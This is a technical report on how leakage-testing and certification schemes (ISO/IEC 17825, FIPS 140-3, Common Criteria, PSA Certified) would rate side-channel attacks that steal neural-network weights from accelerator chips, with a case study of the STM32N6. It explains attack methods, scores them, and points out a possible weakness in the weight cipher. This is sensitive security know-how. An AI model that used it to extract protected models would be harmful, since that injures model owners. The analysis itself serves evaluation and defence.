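A second standard, ISO/IEC 20085, covers the measuring equipment. Its first part, *Test tool requirements and test tool calibration methods* (2019), specifies the tools that collect and analyse the signals and explains how to operate them. The second part (2020) specifies how to calibrate these tools against the metrics in ISO/IEC 17825. ISO/IEC reviewed both parts in 2025 and kept them in force.

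Noisy equipment makes a pass more likely. Calibration can reveal an insensitive instrument, but the tester still has to find the right place for the probe on each new chip.

### Whitnall and Oswald's critique

Whitnall and Oswald criticised the 2016 procedure in *A critical analysis of ISO 17825* (2019). Saarinen cites their objection that the standard fixed the threshold without considering how many time samples the laboratory tests. Zheng and colleagues cite the same objection and a second one, that a test with only two groups can miss a leak if the traces that differ from each other end up in the same group.

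The procedure that Saarinen outlines has no second set of traces to remove false alarms. At the usual false-alarm rate of 6.8 in a million per sample, a module with no leakage would fail 99.9 percent of the time if its traces had a million independent samples.

The test also often misses small leaks. If the laboratory splits the 10,000 traces for Level 3 evenly, a leak with a d of 0.04, or 4 percent of the noise, would typically produce a t of 2. The chance that t crosses 4.5 at a given time sample is about 0.6 percent.

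A long computation can therefore fail by chance alone, while a short one can pass despite a real leak. Chance failures would be especially common for neural networks because their traces are long.

### Choosing the number of traces from the size of the leak

A 2021 working draft of the new edition, which Saarinen describes, changed the calculation. It starts from the smallest leak that the test should detect, with a d of 0.04 for Level 3 and 0.01 for Level 4. The threshold C and the total number of traces N then depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed leaks. For two equal groups,

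$$N \approx \frac{4\,(C + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

where $z_\beta$ is 1.645 if the test may miss such a leak 5 percent of the time. To find C, the draft uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole trace by the number of samples. With a rate of 5 percent and 10,000 samples, each sample may raise a false alarm 5 times in a million, which gives a C of about 4.56.

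The table applies this formula to a trace of 10,000 samples. The 5 percent rates are illustrative.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces under the 2016 edition | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Smallest leak to detect under the 2021 draft | d = 0.04 | d = 0.01 |
| Chance that the 2016 test detects this leak | 0.6 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Traces needed to detect it 95 percent of the time | 96,000 | 1.5 million |

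The number of traces required grows only slightly with trace length. For a BoMaNet inference, which has 15 million samples, the threshold rises to about 5.9 and Level 4 requires about 2.3 million traces. BoMaNet recorded 2 million traces in a week, so a test of this size is feasible for a small network.

The correction treats neighbouring samples as independent, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary when they are correlated. Zheng and colleagues describe an alternative, higher criticism, which converts the t-value at every sample into a probability and checks whether the whole set of probabilities differs from what a chip with no leakage would produce.

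### Confidence intervals

Another possible reply to the critique is to report a range for the size of the leak instead of only a pass or fail. With n traces per group and a small leak, the 95 percent confidence interval for d at one time sample is approximately

$$\hat d \pm 1.96\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured difference. Suppose two laboratories both measure 0.01 on the same chip, and the buyer will accept a leak of up to 0.04.

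| Traces per group | t | Verdict of the t-test | Confidence interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | Pass | −0.029 to 0.049 |
| 500,000 | 5 | Fail | 0.006 to 0.014 |

The first laboratory passes the chip, but its data cannot rule out a leak above the buyer's limit. The second fails it, although its data show that the leak is well below that limit. If a chip passed only when the whole interval lay within ±0.04, both verdicts would reverse, and a vendor could no longer improve the chance of a pass by recording fewer traces.

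The interval still depends on the noise in the laboratory, because d does. The buyer must also decide how large a leak is acceptable, which requires some idea of what an attacker could do with it.

### From detection to an attack

Saarinen acknowledges that pass-or-fail tests like these do not really measure the effort an attack requires, and that a pass does not translate into a Common Criteria rating, which laboratories base on actual attacks. Zheng and colleagues describe two attempts to assess how useful a leak is to an attacker. One derives the signal-to-noise ratio from the t-value and uses it to estimate an attack's success rate. Its estimates agreed well with real attacks. The other fits a statistical model of how the power draw depends on the key, which can show whether an attacker could exploit the leak.

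Both methods were developed for ciphers, and the first would need changes before it could predict whether an attacker can steal a weight. On a chip that leaks only Hamming weights, an attacker could not distinguish the weights 3 and 6 in the earlier multiplication example with any number of traces, even though a large t would suggest that the attack should succeed.

The new edition therefore addresses only part of the critique. The draft's method deals with false alarms and small leaks, although the published edition may use different values. Detecting a leak still does not show whether an attacker could exploit it, and the introduction now states limits on what a pass can show.

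### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian security standard for cryptographic modules, and vendors generally need to comply with it to sell modules to government. Saarinen wrote in 2022 that the standard mandated testing of side-channel countermeasures and that ISO/IEC 17825 was expected to supply the test methods for levels 3 and 4.

The validation programme can choose its own test metrics. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020) replaced the relevant annex of ISO/IEC 19790 for this purpose. Its publication record lists a draft from October 2019 and the final version from March 2020, with no later revision.

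NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which lists changes to the programme's guidance, has no entries on non-invasive security from July 2023 to 20 November 2026. These records do not show whether every Level 3 or 4 module must currently pass an ISO/IEC 17825 test, since a requirement could stand unchanged without a new announcement. A buyer should ask for the laboratory's leakage results instead of inferring them from the certificate's overall level.

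From 2027, the programme will require vendors to evaluate physical sources of random numbers under several operating conditions. Masking depends on good random numbers, but checking their source would not reveal a leak like ModuloNET's, which appeared when the chip grew hot.

### Declaring the weights as a secret

If a vendor declared a neural network's weights as CSPs to bring the network within the standard, the weights would fit poorly with the standard's examples of CSPs, which are secrets used to protect data or to prove someone's identity. Weights may be valuable, but a thief usually cannot use them to decrypt a message or log in.

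Face recognition is a partial exception. A device that unlocks for its owner stores a reference computed from the owner's face. This reference is biometric authentication data and could reasonably count as a CSP, but the weights of the network that computes it would still be ordinary confidential data.

Even if a laboratory accepted the weights as CSPs, the standard would not require it to test inference, because the tests cover only leakage during cryptographic operations that use keys. A multiplication in a hidden layer is not such an operation, even inside the module.

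A vendor is more likely to encrypt the weights and declare only the key. The chip then handles the model in four steps:

1. It reads the encrypted weights from storage.
2. The cryptographic module decrypts them with the key.
3. The chip moves the decrypted weights to working memory.
4. The accelerator loads the weights and runs the network.

The laboratory tests step 2 for leakage of the key. The standard excludes emissions from keys travelling over an internal bus, and it has no test for weights travelling over one in step 3. The test also does not cover step 4, which produces the signals that attacks on neural networks normally use.

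The module's boundary can make this separation explicit. NIST's guidance allows vendors to validate a cryptographic subsystem that occupies only part of a chip, so the certificate can cover the decryption block but not the accelerator next to it.

Testing the key is still worthwhile. Anyone who recovers it and can copy the encrypted file gets every weight exactly, without having to attack each one separately. Loading the model also gives an attacker many chances to take measurements. AES decrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a 1-megabyte model needs 62,500 decryptions under the same key at every start-up. That is more than six times the number of traces in the 2016 test for Level 3.

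But the test may miss leakage of the weights even during decryption. The AES test by Goodwill and colleagues, for example, covers only the middle third of the encryption. Decryption here outputs the weights, so a laboratory concerned only with the key could leave out the part of the trace that reveals the model.

### Why the test vectors do not transfer

Test vectors are the keys and inputs that a laboratory feeds into the module. Every AES chip performs the same published calculation, so different laboratories can use the same vectors. The standard has test methods for symmetric and asymmetric ciphers, but neural networks differ in their layers, number formats and input sizes, all of which their owners choose.

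Saarinen found that even new ciphers can require new test vectors. In the post-quantum schemes discussed in the paper, the private key includes parts that anyone can derive from the public key. A test that compares one fixed key pair with random pairs would detect those public parts and could fail a module that protects its real secrets. Saarinen therefore proposes artificial private keys in which only the secret part changes, and recommends publishing them so that laboratories run the same test.

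A network needs similar care because a test with random weights may detect the changed output instead of the weights. The tester can avoid this by reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. Suppose two neurons have input weights (3, −1) and (2, 5), and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 4 and 7. If the tester swaps the two neurons and swaps the 4 and the 7, the network computes the same function, but the chip handles different weights at a given moment.

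Group A could use one order throughout, while group B uses a new random order for each run. With integer arithmetic and no overflow, both groups would produce the same output for the same input. This would be a useful test for leakage of that layer's weights, but it could miss signals that depend only on values that do not change with the order.

The tester would have to load a rearranged model before each run in group B and start recording only after loading. In a closed-box test, the tester can do this only if the product's interface allows it. The owner would therefore have to provide a test version of the device, along with vectors for that network. ISO/IEC calls for an evaluation of each specific application in addition to the generic tests, which gives an evaluator a reason to ask for both the test version and the vectors.

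## Common Criteria: rating the cost of stealing a model

A Common Criteria laboratory attacks the product, scores the effort each successful attack required, and compares the lowest score with a threshold. A leakage test under ISO/IEC 17825 gives only a pass or fail, without estimating the effort an attack would take.

### How a laboratory scores an attack

The scoring rules come from SOG-IS, a group of European government certification bodies. Its *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* reached version 3.2.1 in February 2024. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) applies the same points and thresholds to the EU's own scheme. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, also uses this method to rate attacks on software.

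The laboratory scores every attack in two phases. Identification means finding and demonstrating the attack, including building any equipment. It produces a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another copy of the product. Under the rules, the laboratory assumes that a different attacker does this using the script. The general Common Criteria methodology doesn't separate the phases, but smart-card evaluators do because a card issuer needs to know how serious the attack becomes once someone publishes the script.

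The table shows the points for each phase, with identification before the slash and exploitation after it.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 2/2, sensitive (known only to particular teams at the developer) 4/3, critical 6/5, critical+ 9/not practical |
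| Samples of the product | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can adapt one to a new target. Equipment usually counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000 and as bespoke if it costs over €200,000. An open sample is a test unit on which the evaluator can run any software or bypass some protections. On a sample with known secrets, the evaluator knows or chooses the key.

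The attack potential is the sum of all the points. AVA_VAN, the vulnerability analysis part of Common Criteria, has five levels, and the developer names one in the security target. The product passes only if every attack the laboratory finds scores at or above the threshold for that level.

| Lowest score | Product resists attackers with | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
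| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High attack potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

Makers of smart-card chips normally aim for the highest levels in this table. A draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, *prEN 50764* (iTeh Standards, 2026), covers only AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

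ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. Evaluators can extrapolate from partial results instead of finishing every attack, provided they can justify the calculation. The developer can challenge the score before certification, and the certification body decides if the two sides can't agree.

### Scoring the 200-trace attack

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from a laboratory. They apply to an imaginary product built around MaskedNet's circuit without its masking, on which an attack needed 200 traces. I make these assumptions:

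- **Elapsed time:** Finding the leak and writing the analysis takes two or three weeks (3 points). With the script, connecting the probe, recording the traces and computing the weights takes a few hours (3).
- **Expertise:** Adapting CPA to an adder tree takes an expert (5). Someone proficient can follow the script (2).
- **Knowledge:** The attacker has to know which sums the registers hold, and the vendor shares this with customers under a non-disclosure agreement (2). The script then contains it (0).
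- **Samples:** Fewer than ten are enough in both phases (0 and 0).
- **Equipment:** The attacker uses a power-analysis bench that counts as specialised (3 and 4).
- **Open samples:** The product has no masking to switch off, so the attacker needs none (0).

Identification scores 13 and exploitation 9. The total of 22 would satisfy AVA_VAN.3, although the product has no protection at all.

Small changes to the assumptions greatly affect the total. If the vendor publishes the circuit and a cheap oscilloscope is good enough, the total falls to 16. If only particular teams at the vendor know the register layout, it rises to 24. Two competent laboratories could therefore award different levels for the same 200 traces.

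The number of traces has little influence on the rating. BoMaNet recorded 2 million traces in a week, or about 3.3 per second. At that speed, recording 200 traces takes a minute, and recording the roughly 3,700 needed for the second-order attack on the masked version takes 19 minutes. Both fall within the same time band, so MaskedNet's masking might not add any points, provided that an expert could also find the second-order attack within a month.

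At the same recording speed, an attack that needs somewhat more than 2 million traces takes over a week to repeat, which raises the total to 25, enough for AVA_VAN.4. Reaching AVA_VAN.5 through recording time alone would take more than four months of recording in the exploitation phase, or roughly 35 million traces.

### The same attack on a parallel accelerator

Commercial accelerators perform many multiplications at once, so the power draw of each one is mixed with that of the others. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this protects the weights. In the design tested, each unit computes one neuron of a layer. All units receive the same input at once and multiply it by different 8-bit weights, and the attacker sees only the total power.

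They first simulated the attack without measurement noise. With one unit, the correct guess had a correlation of 1. As they added units, its correlation fell, then levelled off well above zero because all the units respond to the same input. When the attack targeted the eighth running total, it levelled off at around 0.4. The shared input also narrowed the gap between the correct guess and the wrong ones, and from about 15 units on, a wrong guess typically had a higher correlation than the correct one.

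They then built the circuit on an FPGA clocked at 1 megahertz. About 20,000 traces were enough to recover two weights together when the circuit had a single unit, but the attack failed even with 100,000 traces when it had eight or more.

More traces would not necessarily help. In most cipher hardware, parallel circuits process different data, so they add independent noise, which averages out over many traces. Here wrong guesses rank above the correct one even in a noise-free simulation, so averaging would not correct the result. With eight to 14 units, though, the correct guess still ranks first in the simulation, so an attacker with better equipment than this experiment used might succeed.

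The result also depends on how the accelerator divides its work. MaskedNet's adder tree is highly parallel too, but parallelism did not protect it because its adders handle different pixels. One-bit weights would be another exception, because the weights of 16 units for each input have only 65,536 combinations, few enough for an attacker to guess them together.

Suppose the second product has 16 units of the kind that Brosch and colleagues studied, with 8-bit weights. The original attack no longer works, but the laboratory has to rate the least demanding attack that does. ENISA's catalogue includes electromagnetic measurements over a small area of the chip. Brosch and colleagues did not test these, but they estimate that for such an attack to work on their FPGA, the probe would have to pick up no more than four units at a time.

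I assume that such an attack succeeds, that an expert needs more than a month to locate the units, and that repeating the attack takes several days. I also assume that removing the chip's package is easy and adds no points.

| Factor | FPGA network, total power | 16-unit accelerator, local probe |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
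| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Illustrative total | 22 | 25 |

Parallelism stops the original attack but adds only three points to the score, just enough to reach the threshold for AVA_VAN.4. If the expert needed less than a month, the score would be 23 and the product would miss that level.

The assumption that a local probe would work may be wrong. Brosch and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights only from filters with one input channel and one output channel. If the laboratory found no working attack, the accelerator would pass, but that result would depend on how well the laboratory had searched.

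Brosch and colleagues conclude that designs with more than 15 parallel units don't need masking if total power is the only concern. They also write that nobody had attacked a neural network with higher-order methods, although second-order attacks on MaskedNet and the rebuilt ModuloNET had already been published. I would treat parallelism as a useful obstacle to attackers but not a replacement for masking.

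### Where the points stop making sense

Both totals are based on the assumption that every thief has to repeat the attack. The scoring rules make an exception for a master key that is the same in every copy of a product. Once someone has extracted the key, the script can include it, so exploitation scores zero points.

A model is often like a master key, in that extracting it from one device compromises every device that uses it. If a company sells a million cameras with the same network, the first attacker to extract the weights can publish them, and others don't need to attack a camera themselves. Encrypting the model with a different key on each device would not prevent this, because the decrypted weights are still the same.

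If a certification body applied the master-key rule to weights, the FPGA network would score 13 and the accelerator 15, and neither would receive a rating. A shared model could hardly reach 31 points. Even an attack by experts in several fields that takes over four months and requires critical information, more than 100 samples and several types of bespoke equipment scores only 29 for identification, excluding open samples and extra points for a package that is hard to remove. To earn a high rating, the developer would have to show that the attack is not practical, which qualifies whatever the total score.

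Whether an attack is practical depends on how long the secret stays useful. ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit, because card issuers usually replace cards and system-wide keys within that time. A bank can also block a stolen card within days. A model's owner has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy, which stays useful as long as the network is competitive.

The time factor is also hard to apply when an attack has to extract millions of weights. In *BarraCUDA*, each weight took six minutes to extract once the traces were ready. At that rate, a network with MaskedNet's 2.9 million weights would take one computer 33 years, which is clearly not practical. With 300 computers it would take 40 days, which scores 8 points in the exploitation phase. ENISA classes hundreds of networked PCs as specialised equipment, the same level as the measuring bench, so the extra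 computers might add no more than a point.

Errors also affect key recovery and model theft differently. An attack that recovers each byte of a 16-byte AES key with a probability of 99.9 percent returns the whole key 98 percent of the time. An attack with the same success rate per weight would get about 2,900 of MaskedNet's weights wrong on average. It would practically never return an exact copy, but the copy might still recognise digits almost as well as the original.

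When an attack recovers only part of a key, ENISA requires the evaluator to explain how an attacker would find the rest. If 28 bits are missing, the attacker can try all 268 million possibilities and check each against a known encryption. An attacker can't try every combination of weights for a missing network layer, but could train a replacement with suitable data. The effort required would then depend mainly on the data, which the table doesn't include as a factor.

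Evaluators would also need to agree on what counts as a successful attack. In the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, recovering a working approximation of the model took far fewer traces than recovering its exact weights. Two laboratories would be rating different attacks if one counted the approximation as theft and the other required an exact clone. The security target therefore has to define success before testing starts.

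The rating also depends on how hard it is to get samples with known secrets, which make template attacks possible. For a smart card, this difficulty can add up to 9 points. But many accelerators let any customer load a model, so an attacker can buy an accelerator and choose every weight in the model it runs. Such a sample would count as public and add no points.

### A certified hardware core

A vendor can still submit an accelerator for evaluation, and there is a precedent for certifying a single block of circuitry. TÜV Rheinland (2022) certified a set of AES cores from Rambus, which are circuit designs that chip makers can build into their own products. It certified them under the Dutch scheme after the laboratory SGS Brightsight in Delft evaluated them.

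The certificate is valid from 29 July 2022 to 29 July 2027. Its level is EAL4, one of seven standard packages of evaluation requirements, with three additions. Two are stricter security at the development sites and more detailed testing of the design. The third is AVA_VAN.5, which replaces the AVA_VAN.3 that EAL4 normally requires. To meet AVA_VAN.5, a product has to withstand every attack that the laboratory rates below 31 points.

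An accelerator's array of multipliers could be a TOE in the same way, with the vendor claiming that it keeps the weights confidential during inference. Unlike the vendor of an AES core, the accelerator's vendor would have to supply or specify a model for the test and define what counts as stealing it.

The certificate covers only one version of the cores, in the configuration the laboratory evaluated. This would matter for a masked accelerator because its leakage also depends on placement and routing, so the chip maker would need new measurements before relying on the core's result.

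How much of the certificate is recognised also depends on the buyer's country. European members of SOG-IS recognise such certificates up to EAL7, but recognition under the worldwide arrangement stops at EAL2. A customer outside Europe may therefore have no obligation to accept the AVA_VAN.5 rating, the part of the certificate most relevant to side channels.

### Protection profiles for keys, but not for models

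Rambus's certificate lists no protection profile. An accelerator vendor would probably have to do without one too and write the claims in its security target from scratch.

The closest existing class may be dedicated security components, which are covered by a 2025 protection profile. These are hardware blocks with their own firmware that create, store and use keys, identities and authorisation data for the rest of a device. Such a component could hold the key that decrypts a model but would not run the network, so the profile leaves the same gap as a FIPS 140-3 validation.

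The vendor may not be able to fill that gap by adding a claim. Patel (2026), in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, describes the US system of exact conformance, in which a security target must match its profile requirement for requirement. A vendor who wanted the weights protected during inference would need a different profile under that system.

I know of no protection profile that lists model weights as an asset or covers neural accelerators as a product class. Patel's discussion suggests one reason. Profiles work well when a laboratory can check requirements one by one against a list, such as permitted ciphers and key sizes. For a learned function, Patel considers it an open question what a requirement should claim and how anyone would test it. A profile limited to leakage during multiplication would avoid part of this problem, because the laboratory would not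 have to judge whether the network's answers are right.

### How a first evaluation could go wrong

Patel, a former evaluator at a US laboratory, sorts the recurring failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| E1, scope | The TOE is too broad or too narrow, or relies too heavily on functions outside it |
| E2, profile conformance | The product lacks something that its profile requires |
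| E3, requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| E4, evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| E5, cryptography | The vendor cannot support exact claims about components that others built |
| E6, functional testing | Testing is thinner where the product is harder to test |
| E7, vulnerability analysis | Buyers take a limited search for a full-scale attack |
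| E8, guidance | The instructions do not lead users to the certified configuration |
| E9, drift | The product or its settings change after certification |

The classification draws on public records and on one person's experience with network and server products between 2019 and 2021. It gives no figures for how often each failure occurs. Applying it to accelerators is my extrapolation. Five of the classes seem especially relevant.

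The obvious mistake in scope would be to certify only the root of trust, but Patel also describes the opposite error of including too much. A vendor who includes a licensed component in the TOE has to provide evidence about the component's design, and the evaluation stalls if the supplier refuses to share it. A chip maker that buys its accelerator design from another company should get a contract that requires the supplier to provide this evidence.

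Evaluating the random number generator, which a masked accelerator depends on heavily, can cause a similar delay. In the profile-based evaluations that Patel describes, the vendor has to identify the physical source of a device's randomness and provide raw output from it. That source is often in another company's chip, and many devices cannot store or export enough of its output.

Functional testing is difficult when the laboratory has to provoke a failure that the finished product doesn't allow. Patel notes that evaluators then rely on a modified build, so the tested product differs from the one on sale. Leakage tests of masked networks have the same problem, because the usual control experiment turns off the random numbers. The vendor should plan for a test mode that changes only this, and must make sure customers can't activate it.

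Time and evaluators' existing knowledge limit vulnerability analysis. Patel gives the example of ROCA, a flaw in RSA key generation that researchers found in chips certified at high assurance levels. Card laboratories have decades of experience with attacks on ciphers, but the attacks they have catalogued mostly concern keys, PINs and program flow. A first evaluation of an accelerator would therefore depend more on whether the evaluators follow neural network research. Patel recommends that vendors buy deeper testing separately when they expect stronger attackers than the certificate covers.

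Drift could be the hardest problem to avoid, because a certificate applies to a fixed version and a learned component becomes a new version whenever its weights change. If the vendor includes the weights in the TOE, a retrained model falls outside the certificate. Excluding them can keep the certificate valid after an update, but the laboratory will have tested the accelerator with different weights. An unprotected chip may leak some values more clearly than others, so the security target should state which layer types, number formats and model sizes the tests covered.

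## Two certified microcontroller families with neural accelerators: STM32N6 and PSOC Edge

Two lighter schemes have already certified chips that contain neural accelerators. SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms), also the European standard EN 17927, adapts Common Criteria to connected devices and their chips. PSA Certified, which Arm and other companies founded in 2019, evaluates a chip's root of trust. GlobalPlatform maintains SESIP and now governs PSA Certified, whose levels 2 and 3 are based on SESIP.

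### What the levels test

At PSA level 1, the developer fills in a questionnaire. From level 2 on, a laboratory has a fixed amount of time to attack the root of trust. The laboratory scores attacks with the point system used for smart cards, which covers time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment. It normally awards no points for open samples, on the assumption that attackers can buy chips that are not yet locked.

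The 2024 edition of the scheme's attack catalogue, by PSA Certified (2024), lists the attacks that a chip has to resist at each level:

| Level | Scores of the attacks | Can the attacker use physical access to repeat the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–15 | No, in most cases |
| 3 | 0–20 | Yes |
| 4 | 0–24 | Yes |

Levels 3 and 4 therefore have the same point thresholds as AVA_VAN.3 and AVA_VAN.4 in a Common Criteria evaluation. PSA Certified (2025) describes the level 3 attacker as capable of "enhanced-basic physical and software attacks".

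In one example from the catalogue, an expert needs up to a month to find a way of disturbing the power supply so that the chip skips its signature check. Someone proficient can then repeat the attack on another chip within a day. Both steps need specialised equipment. The attack scores 20 points, which is exactly the level 3 limit, so a level 3 chip has to resist it. If repeating the attack took up to a week, it would score 21, and a chip vulnerable to it could still pass.

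SESIP level 3 is similar, but according to STMicroelectronics' *Cybersecurity information for certified products* (2026), the evaluation concentrates on software attacks and includes physical ones only where the profile requires them. The evaluation covers services such as secure boot, key storage, encryption and updates. The company tells customers to identify the parts of their system outside the TOE and assess those parts themselves.

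PSA evaluations divide a chip's software into a secure part, which contains the root of trust, and a non-secure part for the operating system and ordinary applications. The most important assumption for a model's owner is that the attacker can already run code in the non-secure part, and the laboratory gives no points for achieving this. If a camera's recognition program runs there, the evaluation assumes that the attacker controls the program that uses the model.

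### The attack catalogue

The newest edition, GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), lists side-channel attacks on AES and RSA and timing attacks on AES and on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It has no entry for neural networks, and neither does the 2024 edition. The older edition gives these example scores:

| Attack | Points | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a key from external flash memory | 13 | 2, 3 and 4 |
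| Power analysis of AES with ChipWhisperer, an inexpensive open-source kit | 17 | 3 and 4 |
| Reading an RSA key from visible patterns in a trace | 19 | 3 and 4 |
| Statistical power analysis of RSA | 21 | 4 |
| Probing the lines to external working memory | 21 | 4 |
| Power analysis of a hardened AES | 23 | 4 |
| Opening the chip and probing its internal flash | 30 | None |

The catalogue lists these attacks as examples, and laboratories choose their tests after a risk analysis, so a laboratory can attack a neural network even if the catalogue has no entry for it. But the TOE is the root of trust, so an evaluator has little reason to spend limited time on an accelerator outside it.

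Even with the accelerator inside the TOE, the result would depend on how the laboratory treats the model. In the previous section's illustrative scoring, stealing the weights from an unprotected network scored 22 points, and stealing them from a 16-unit accelerator scored 25. With those scores, an unprotected network could pass level 3 and the accelerator level 4.

If the laboratory treats the model as a class secret, the scores fall to 13 and 15, and both chips would fail levels 3 and 4. The catalogue uses this term for a secret that every copy of a product shares, like the master keys in the smart-card rules. Its example is a key that authorises new software on every device.

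### The STM32N6 certificate

STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 is a family of microcontrollers for cameras and audio devices. Its Neural-ART accelerator runs at 1 gigahertz and performs up to 600 billion operations per second. If the company counts each multiplication and each addition as one operation, as is usual, the accelerator performs up to about 300 multiplications per clock cycle.

According to PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm-based 32-bit MCU* (2025), the family has a level 3 certificate dated 26 April 2025, with Riscure as the evaluation laboratory. The certificate applies to hardware version 2.0 and version 5.1 of the boot ROM, the permanent program that runs first and checks the next one. The evaluation followed profile JSADEN018, which GlobalPlatform lists as the level 3 profile for root-of-trust components.

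The chip does not leave the factory in its certified state. Until the customer locks the chip, the boot ROM checks the software's signature but ignores an invalid one. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* (2025) explains how to set up the certified configuration, mostly by setting fuses, which are bits that nobody can clear afterward.

| Setting | Certified configuration |
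|---|---|
| Life cycle | Locked, so the chip starts only with signed software |
| Signature check | On, using public keys whose combined hash is in the fuses |
| Encryption of the boot image (the first program the boot ROM loads) | Optional |
| AES engine that decrypts the boot image | The one with side-channel protection, selected by a fuse |
| Diagnostic messages during start-up | Off |
| Password for returning a faulty chip to the maker | Stored in the fuses and locked |
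| Debugging access | Off after a cold start |
| Tamper sensors | Off by default |
| Firewalls between parts of the chip | Left at their default settings |

With the firewalls at their default settings, the first program can access every resource on the chip. The customer has to decide which programs may read the memory that holds the model.

Customers also have to program some of the protection themselves. For sensitive operations, STMicroelectronics tells them to calculate twice and compare the results, insert random delays, and check that no step was skipped. For AES, the program should reverse each operation and compare the result with the original data. These measures mainly protect against attacks that cause errors, but running an inference twice would give an attacker a second trace of the same computation.

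### Is the accelerator inside the TOE?

The security target (TN1562) should specify whether the TOE includes the accelerator or the cipher that protects its weights. The guidance lists this document as a reference, but I could not find a public copy, so I cannot confirm whether the TOE includes either.

The other documents suggest that it doesn't. The profile is for a root-of-trust component, and the guidance gives no instructions for using the accelerator or encrypting weights. The guidance names two engines that customers must use for cryptography that resists physical attacks, one for AES and one for RSA and elliptic-curve operations. If weight encryption were also covered by a certified claim, it would normally need instructions too, because its protection depends on how the customer chooses and stores the key.

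A customer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be able to get the security target from the company. That document should show whether the weights are listed as an asset and whether any requirement mentions the accelerator.

### The weight cipher

STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU on STM32N6* explains how a developer encrypts a model. A computer sends the unencrypted weights and a key to a development board, the accelerator encrypts the weights, and the board sends them back. In the example, about 20 kilobytes take 0.2 seconds. The developer then writes the encrypted file to the product's external flash memory.

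During inference, the accelerator decrypts the weights as they arrive, which adds only three or four clock cycles of delay. The cipher is symmetric and its own inverse, so encrypting a value twice with the same key and settings restores the original. The result depends on the memory address, so an attacker can't move an encrypted weight to another address and have it decrypt correctly. The example uses a 128-bit key and 12 rounds, a number the company describes as a compromise between security and latency. Software sets the number of rounds, so developers should check that nobody has lowered it.

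The company does not name a published cipher. One simple cipher with these properties would calculate a pad, a string of bits, from the key and the address, then combine it with the weight by exclusive or:

```
weight 3 at address A:   00000011 ⊕ 10110101 = 10110110
decrypting it:           10110110 ⊕ 10110101 = 00000011
weight 3 at address B:   00000011 ⊕ 01101001 = 01101010
```

If the real cipher works this way, updating a model under the same key would be risky. Suppose the weight at address A changes to 5 in a new version, and this encrypts to 10110000. XORing the old and new encrypted values cancels the pad and gives 00000110, which is 3 ⊕ 5. An attacker who knows the old weights, perhaps because the first version was a public model, could calculate all the new ones.

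A developer can check for this by encrypting a file of zeros and a file of random weights with the same key and addresses. If the XOR of the two results equals the random weights, the cipher uses a pad. Even if it doesn't, the same weight at the same address always gives the same encrypted value under the same settings, so someone who copies the flash before and after an update can see which parts of the model changed. A new key for each version would avoid both problems.

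The cipher's speed also raises doubts about its side-channel protection. It completes 12 rounds in three or four cycles, or three to four rounds per cycle. The masked circuits described earlier need registers to control glitches, and each register typically adds a cycle. Ordinary masking would therefore be hard to fit into that time unless the chip does part of the calculation before the weights arrive.

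The *System security* chapter of the chip's reference manual lists a separate set of cipher engines for general data in external memory, with a feature that increases protection against side-channel attacks. It describes the engines on the accelerator's bus only as low-latency. This is weak evidence that the weight cipher is unprotected, because a feature list can leave things out, but it gives no reason to assume that the cipher is protected.

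In November 2025, STMicroelectronics published an advisory on the driver for one of those general-purpose engines, *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (2025). As the title indicates, the driver could encrypt data with a key of zero, which an attacker could easily guess. The guidance places software packages outside the TOE, so a flaw like this can expose encrypted data without contradicting the certificate.

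### One weight, from flash to multiplier

Suppose the developer stores a weight of 3 in external flash. The table shows the path of this weight from the developer's computer through an inference and lists the tests that the public documents support.

| Stage | State of the weight | Test |
|---|---|---|
| File on the developer's computer | Plain | Outside chip certification |
| External flash and the lines to the chip | Encrypted by the weight cipher | None documented |
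| Decryption at the accelerator's bus interface | Encrypted on arrival, plain afterwards | None documented |
| Wires and buffers inside the accelerator | Plain | None documented |
| Multiplier | Plain, multiplied by an input | None documented |
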